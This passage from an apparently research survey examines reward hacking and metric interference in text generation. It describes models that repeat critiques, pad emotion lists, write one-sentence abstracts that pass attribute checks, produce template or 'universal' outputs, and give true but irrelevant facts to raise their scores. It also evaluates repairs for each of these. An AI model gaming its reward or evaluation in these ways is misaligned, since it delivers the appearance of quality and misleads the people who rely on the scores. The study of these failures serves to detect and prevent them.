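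A greedy search like the one for QuestEval would also be practical. To choose ten sentences from three articles with 80 sentences in total, it would score 80 candidate summaries, then 79, and so on down to 71, for a total of 755 calls to the extractor. No one seems to have tried it, so we don't know how bad the summaries would be.

Prism-src scores text using a translation model's probabilities, which depend on every word. Topic F1 is less like a generator in this respect, because it depends only on the extracted topics and so does not favour any style.

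Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose what a system does, not to measure progress. They accept that some qualities, such as fluency or faithfulness to the source, must be measured without a reference, but they would report those scores without trying to maximise them. Topic scores are well suited to diagnosis. In the flood example, the editor could use the table of similarities to find the two topics with the weakest matches, the dam inspection and relief funding.

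Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, had earlier judged the method behind Prism-src more favourably. They compared the outputs of competing systems with the scoring model's own translations. If the metric were biased towards output like its own, it should have ranked the most similar systems too high and the least similar too low. It made mistakes in both directions, and they found no evidence of a strong bias. The scoring model was about average as a translator in most of the language pairs tested, as measured by BLEU, a reference-based metric. But it correctly ranked 88% of the 885 pairs of systems that people had rated as clearly different, compared with 87% for BLEU. It also ranked more of these pairs the wrong way round, 61 against BLEU's 37.

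Deutsch and colleagues reply that their correlations demonstrate a bias, and that the earlier study only failed to find that the bias harmed the rankings. Both results can be true, because the systems Agrawal and colleagues ranked were competition entries that nobody had built to score well on that metric. A metric may rank such systems fairly but fail once people optimise for it.

### Evaluating with the metric that made the choice

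When a metric has been used to select outputs, a higher score on that metric is weak evidence of quality. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a common way to choose among candidate translations. It uses the other candidates as references and keeps the translation that is most similar to them on average, according to some metric. In one study, MBR decoding with COMET, a reference-based relative of COMET-QE, was used to choose from 20 English-to-Chinese candidates. The COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. Ordinarily, such a rise in COMET would mean that people almost certainly preferred the new translations. In a 2024 competition, a system that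 selected its output with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people.

Evaluating with a different metric can still give inflated scores if it shares weaknesses with the metric used for selection. Selecting translations with BLEURT, a neural metric like COMET, also inflated COMET scores relative to word-matching metrics. To correct for this, Pombal and colleagues train a model to predict the affected metric's score from those of several others, using translations selected without any metric. In their main test, the correction left the accuracy of system rankings at 0.828 and raised it only from 0.678 to 0.685 for the best systems.

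Kovacs and colleagues measured the effect with professional-style error ratings of 400 passages per language pair. They drew 128 translations of each passage from Gemini and chose among them with various metrics. Selection with a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In a few cases, the selected translations scored better on other neural metrics, but people rated them significantly worse.

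The selected translations tended to be more fluent but less accurate. In one example, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet. Two metrics ranked highest a fluent translation saying that it was out of stock, while two others gave this translation lower scores. Averaging the candidates' ranks across several metrics produced translations that people rated as significantly better than those from greedy decoding, presumably because the metrics make different mistakes. However, only one person rated each translation.

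For Li and colleagues' trained model on Multi-News, selection by an embedding-based score raised ROUGE but neither BERTScore nor LLM2Vec. This differs from the interference in translation, where neural metrics usually rise and word-matching ones fall, and it makes a weakness shared by embedding models an unlikely explanation for the gain. Shared phrasing is a more likely explanation, because Multi-News gold summaries reuse many of the sources' words and topic F1 gives higher scores to summaries that do the same. This would also fit the smaller ROUGE gain for the trained model on Multi-XScience, where gold summaries use more words of their own.

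### How many candidates are too many

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence with Qwen2.5 models and kept the one that scored highest on CometKiwi, a reference-free metric. They found both a large benefit and severe harm from this procedure.

Four bilingual annotators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 passages for each model size. The average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest (72 billion). The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

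For English into Icelandic, which the models write badly, selecting from large pools made the translations worse. Scores from CometKiwi and the other neural metrics kept rising, but scores based on matching characters fell sharply for every model except the largest. The selected translations often mixed Icelandic with Chinese. In one example, a single garbled Icelandic attempt scored 0.30, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 attempts scored 0.80 but was almost entirely in Chinese.

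The Japanese result seems to contradict Kovacs and colleagues, who saw no general benefit from selecting with one metric. One reason may be that Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample, which is often worse than greedy output. Selection had many poor samples to reject, especially from the smaller models. Li's baseline is also an average over random samples, from a very small model, so part of the gain from best-of-eight may come from rejecting unlucky samples. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much.

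A simple model explains how a little selection can help while a lot does harm. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.4 with quality among ordinary candidates, but one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the score. Such a candidate always wins, and its quality is three standard deviations below average. The expected change in quality, in standard deviations, is then:

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Expected change in quality |
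|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | +0.54 |
| 64 | 6% | +0.69 |
| 128 | 12% | +0.55 |
| 1,024 | 64% | −1.46 |

With eight candidates, nearly every choice is between ordinary texts, where the score carries some information, but the winner among a thousand is usually an exploit. The Icelandic translations resemble the larger case, except that the models were so weak in Icelandic that few good candidates competed with the Chinese ones. Direct search is riskier still, because it can find an exploit that the model would almost never write by itself.

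The best number of candidates depends on how often a given model exploits a given score, and nobody has measured this for topic F1. Li's results cover only pools of eight. Raters who don't know the pool size could judge the winners from pools of 8, 64 and 512 summaries to find where quality stops rising with the score. Topic F1 may have such a point, because in the similar experiment on learned reward models, true quality rises and then falls.

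## Reports of gaming when similar scores were used as rewards

Nobody seems to have reported a model gaming topic F1 itself, but researchers have described models gaming several similar rewards, in tasks ranging from summarising news to naming the emotions in a video clip. These reports show which tricks models can find, but not how often they find them, because a team that sees no gaming has little reason to write about it.

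### Longer lists and repeated items

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge other models' answers. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and picks one as better. With only two options, a judge can easily pick the right answer for bad reasons. In several leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

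The team therefore rewarded the critique as well as the choice. A language model listed the points in the judge's critique and in a human critique of the same answers, then matched the two lists. Recall is the share of the human's points that the judge also made, and precision is the share of the judge's points that the human also made.

Before training, they tested these scores on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. The most accurate combination used Gemini 2.5 Pro to match all the points and scored them by recall. It classified 94% of the critiques correctly, compared with 86% for F1 on the same points.

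Recall was the score that agreed best with human labels before training, but it failed as a training reward. The judge learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised recall but made the judge's benchmark results worse.

The team then used F1 on the core points only and gave the judge a bonus if F1 exceeded 0.5. This worked for longer, but late in training the critiques became very long. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell, because the judge had begun to repeat identical critiques.

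Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward, but a matcher that counts every copy would be enough to cause this. Suppose the human made two points and the judge made four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.33. If the judge repeats the matching point three more times, four of its seven points match, F1 rises to 0.53 and the critique receives the bonus. Topic precision has the same weakness, as the earlier example of repeating "flood damage" showed.

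To repair the reward, they told the matcher to check first whether the judge was repeating its arguments. They don't report a comparison with and without this check. The source of the fault is also uncertain. A second model predicted the critique reward where no human critique existed, and the judge may have exploited that model instead of the matcher.

This reward has nearly the same structure as topic F1, since both compare two lists in both directions. Unlike topic F1, it needs a human critique and doesn't limit the length of the judge's list. Topic F1 uses only five phrases per summary, which prevents long lists of topics but not repetition among the five.

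Removing duplicates before scoring can create a different problem. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-R1*, trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip, with no fixed vocabulary. The reward compares the model's list with human labels as follows:

1. It reduces different forms of a word to one, such as "happier" to "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with a single word, such as "joyful" with "happy".
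3. It replaces specific emotions with broader ones, using an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related emotions.
4. It removes duplicates and computes F1 on the remaining groups.
5. It averages the result over five different wheels.

The model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words. Extra synonyms did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance to match a human label. For example, if "anxious" matches one of two human labels, F1 is 0.67. Adding "worried", "nervous" and "uneasy" leaves it at 0.67, as long as all four words belong to the same group.

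The researchers noticed the problem in the outputs, which were tedious to read and slow to generate. They could not have detected it from the test score, because it used the same formula as the reward.

They tried three length penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words than people did. A follow-up study, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the fuller results. In the table, p is the number of words the model lists and t is the number of human labels.

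| Factor when p is greater than t | Value for p = 6, t = 3 | Test score, one run | Test score, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 68.39 | not reported |
| 1 ÷ (p − t + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |
| t ÷ p | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| log t ÷ log p | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The strictest one also degraded the reward, so the team recommend the other two. The gamed model has the highest score in the table, so anyone using this metric alone would have judged it the best.

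The mildest penalty is flawed as printed, because log t is zero when people gave only one label, and any longer list then loses its entire reward.

Topic F1 would have the same loophole if the extractor had to list distinct phrases, as the earlier example of "flooded homes" and "water damage" showed.

### Texts that pass every check

A model can also satisfy a list of requirements with a text that is useless for its purpose. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate artificial scientific abstracts that resemble a private collection while revealing little about any document in it. The model receives eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the goal of the study, and writes an abstract to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then extracts the same eight attributes from the abstract, and the reward is the share that agree with the ones the model was given.

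Before reinforcement learning, the model got 53% of the attributes right. Training raised this share but sharply lowered MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones. The model had learned to write a single sentence instead of an abstract.

One such text is a 16-word question about whether changing how fruit flies form spatial memories preserves the adaptability of connections between nerve cells in their larvae. It scored eight out of eight. The requirement to mention no specific disease was easy to meet by omission. The word "Drosophila" satisfied two requirements, because the scorer also counted it as evidence that the study relied on animal replicates. The text reports no methods or results and is far shorter than the real abstracts in the collection, which average about 300 tokens.

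To repair this, Hu and colleagues added a second training objective that kept the model close to ordinary abstracts. For each set of attributes, the model from before reinforcement learning wrote nine abstracts, and the team kept the one that matched the most attributes. They then trained the model to raise the reward and to imitate these selected abstracts at the same time:

Total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + γ × imitation loss

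A lower loss is better. The weight γ fell from 2 to 0.5 during training, so that the model first stayed close to the examples and could later move further from them to improve its control of the attributes.

With this anchor, the model matched the attributes about as well as after reinforcement learning alone and kept a high MAUVE score. Imitation alone gave less control over the attributes. Anchoring to the best of nine abstracts also worked much better than anchoring to unselected ones. The attribute score was therefore useful for choosing among nine ordinary texts but harmful as the only training target, which fits the earlier contrast between light selection and heavy optimisation.

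This reward resembles topic coverage more than topic F1, because it checks whether listed items are present and does not penalise other content. But topic F1 would not prevent the trick, because a sentence that names five source topics can have high coverage and perfect precision. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the length reward discouraged such short texts.

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), an older study, used a reward closer in purpose to topic coverage to train a summariser on news articles without human summaries. The program blanked out the 15 most distinctive words of each article, and a second model tried to restore them with the help of the summary. The coverage score was the share of blanks the second model filled correctly, minus the share it could fill without the summary. This subtraction, which has no equivalent in topic F1, removes credit for words the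 model could guess from the rest of the article.

The full reward was five times coverage plus a fluency score from a language model. The summariser still repeated phrases, stopped in the middle of sentences and sometimes used the template "X talks with Y about the Z" for every article. Filling the slots with names and keywords reliably earned a small coverage score, but often produced a false statement.

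Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points for any of the following:

- a sequence of three words that occurs twice in the summary
- a summary that reaches the length limit without a marker for its end
- a word that appears in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries

This penalty is heavy because the trained model's average coverage and fluency correspond to a total of about 2.6 points. In the finished models, 2% of summaries still triggered the repetition rule, 5% the unfinished-sentence rule and 2.5% the template rule. These low rates suggest that the rules worked, but they don't show how often a model trained without the rules would trigger them.

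The rules also didn't make the summaries accurate. One of the researchers read 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. The coverage-trained model's summaries contradicted the article in 24% of cases and had a badly constructed sentence in 18%. The figures were 11% and 7% for a system that was trained on human summaries and mostly copied its source. Yet the coverage-trained model's summaries had a higher average coverage score than the human summaries (0.404 against 0.392) and used fewer words.

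Its summariser was a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. Li and colleagues' later models did not repeat topic words excessively, but nobody counted their factual errors, which are the more serious problem, so it is unknown whether training on topic F1 leads to them.

### True statements about the wrong subject

The previous examples mostly concern coverage. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a comparable problem with precision. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give long answers to factual questions. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward was

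Factual precision = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)

In one early experiment, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but hardly addressed the question.

The team also report that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers, because one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. In their main comparison, though, the precision reward increased the number of supported claims. This may be partly because the formula adds 1 to the denominator, so a single correct claim scores only 0.50, while thirty score 0.97.

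They then tried two additional rewards, one for detail and one for relevance. The detail reward was proportional to the logarithm of 1 plus the number of supported claims. The model earned the relevance reward when an LLM judge preferred its answer to a reference model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

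| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to precision fixed most of this and lowered precision by less than two points. A higher weight on detail brought the problem back.

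These are the clearest figures in this group of studies, because the win rate comes from a different model than the one that judged relevance in training. The team also used different models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation. But no people rated the answers, so the evidence still depends on GPT-4o's preferences.

Topic precision compares a summary only with its sources, so it would catch the immigration-law answer if the sources did not discuss immigration law. A summary could still score well by covering a few safe subjects that match the sources closely and leaving out the news. Li and colleagues did not see this when they rewarded topic precision alone, as coverage also rose, but they optimised only lightly.

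### Earlier results in summarisation and translation

Gaming of text metrics predates current language models. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2018) rewarded a summariser for its ROUGE score. Laban and colleagues report that this led to unreadable summaries. Paulus and colleagues addressed the problem by combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on human summaries, and Hu's team later did much the same with selected abstracts.

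Li and colleagues' results suggest that a ROUGE reward is less dangerous today. Their ROUGE-trained model broke down into long, repetitive text less often than the model without this training. It started from a pretrained model that already wrote fluently, and its training included a length reward and a KL penalty, but nobody rated its readability.

Learned rewards can also be gamed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries and then optimised summarisers against it. With light optimisation, people preferred the new summaries. With more optimisation, the model's predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the two were negatively related.

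Gao and colleagues later described this pattern with two formulas. They used a large reward model as the true measure of quality and smaller ones as proxies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in true reward is approximately

Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the harm from further optimisation, and both have to be estimated from experiments. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The decline under reinforcement learning is therefore slower relative to the position of the peak, although reinforcement learning typically moves much further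 from the starting model than best-of-n.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues (2026) analysed the same pattern and tied the limit on true quality to the amount of preference data. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of one cause. When they kept the model that predicted their critique reward fixed during training, it became less accurate because the judge's critiques no longer resembled those it had learned from. It stayed accurate when they updated it along with the judge.

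Topic F1 is not trained on preferences, so Gao's formulas may not describe it. But like Gao's reward models, its extractor and encoder stay fixed while the summaries change, and either could become less reliable on unusual text.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to raise their scores on BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human one. They found "universal translations", sentences that score well whatever the correct translation is. Adding a training objective that depends on the individual words of the human translation reduced the problem. The 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues found a milder form of over-optimisation when a single neural metric was used to choose between translations. People sometimes rated the chosen translations significantly worse.

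A universal output is hard to notice when a program scores one text at a time. Laban's template rule works because it compares summaries of different articles. For topic F1, the mismatched-source control described earlier could also help detect universal outputs. If scores against mismatched sources rose during training, the model might be learning vague phrases that fit almost any article.

### Which repairs have been tested

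A repair has good support if researchers trained one model with it and another without it, and otherwise kept the training the same. Such a comparison is called an ablation. Only some of the repairs have passed this test:

| Repair | Study | Ablation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Lian and colleagues | Yes | Overlong lists stopped, and the test score fell by less than one point |
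| Penalty or check for repetition | Laban and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | None reported | Repetition was rare in Laban's finished models |
| KL penalty | Hu and colleagues | No | One-sentence abstracts appeared despite the penalty |
| Added relevance reward | Chen and colleagues | Yes | The win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4% |
| Imitation of selected texts | Hu and colleagues | Yes | MAUVE stayed high, with similar control of attributes |
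| Critique reward only for correct choices | Wang and colleagues | Yes | The average benchmark score rose slightly |

The last result is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average of 0.648 for the full method and 0.628 for the version that also rewards critiques after wrong choices. But the full method's seven benchmark scores average 0.634, so the actual difference is about 0.006.

Length penalties are easy to compute and work well against padding, but they don't measure whether the remaining words are useful. Chen and colleagues trained another model on pairs of better and worse answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Its factual precision rose to 67.8%, almost the same as with the precision and relevance rewards, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Li and colleagues' length reward also wouldn't stop a model from filling a summary of the right length with phrases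 from the source.

A KL penalty limits how far the model can move, but not in which direction. Hu's team started with a coefficient of 0.2, and the model still learned the one-sentence trick. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but it might also have prevented the improvement they wanted. Lian and colleagues removed the penalty because it held performance back, and removing it may have made it easier for their model to drift into long lists. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not give a better true reward at the same KL divergence.

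Adding a reward helps only if it measures what the old one misses. Chen's relevance reward did, but the detail reward further encouraged the model to add loosely related facts. Lian and colleagues also found that more rewards can do harm. Their emotion model scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning, 66.49 after training with rewards for accuracy and correct format, and 59.53 with all five of their rewards. One of the extra rewards, based on another model's judgement of whether the description fitted the video, also lowered the score when used alone.

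Testing with a different evaluator can reveal gaming, though it doesn't prevent it. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) did this in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, for scores close to topic coverage and precision. They trained summarisers on FineSurE's ratings of completeness and conciseness, which are based on key facts instead of topic phrases. Their training objective makes a model assign higher probability to summaries with better ratings. The prompt can also ask for a more complete, a more concise or a balanced summary.

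To check for reward hacking, they evaluated the summaries with G-Eval+, another model-based method. Their trained Llama model still did better overall than the untrained one, so the gain was not specific to FineSurE. But when the prompt asked for completeness, G-Eval+ still rated nearly all the models higher on conciseness, although training reduced the imbalance. By FineSurE's ratings, the trained Llama model had favoured completeness as requested.

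Liu and colleagues also compared the output with human summaries and found smaller gains on ROUGE and BERTScore. In a separate test, five people compared 60 pairs of summaries that the model wrote under different instructions. The two summaries in each pair had the same number of sentences, so sentence count could not decide the result. People picked the summary written under the stronger instruction for completeness 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the instructions affect content in a way readers notice, but it doesn't show that the trained model writes better summaries than the untrained model, because people compared only the trained model's summaries.
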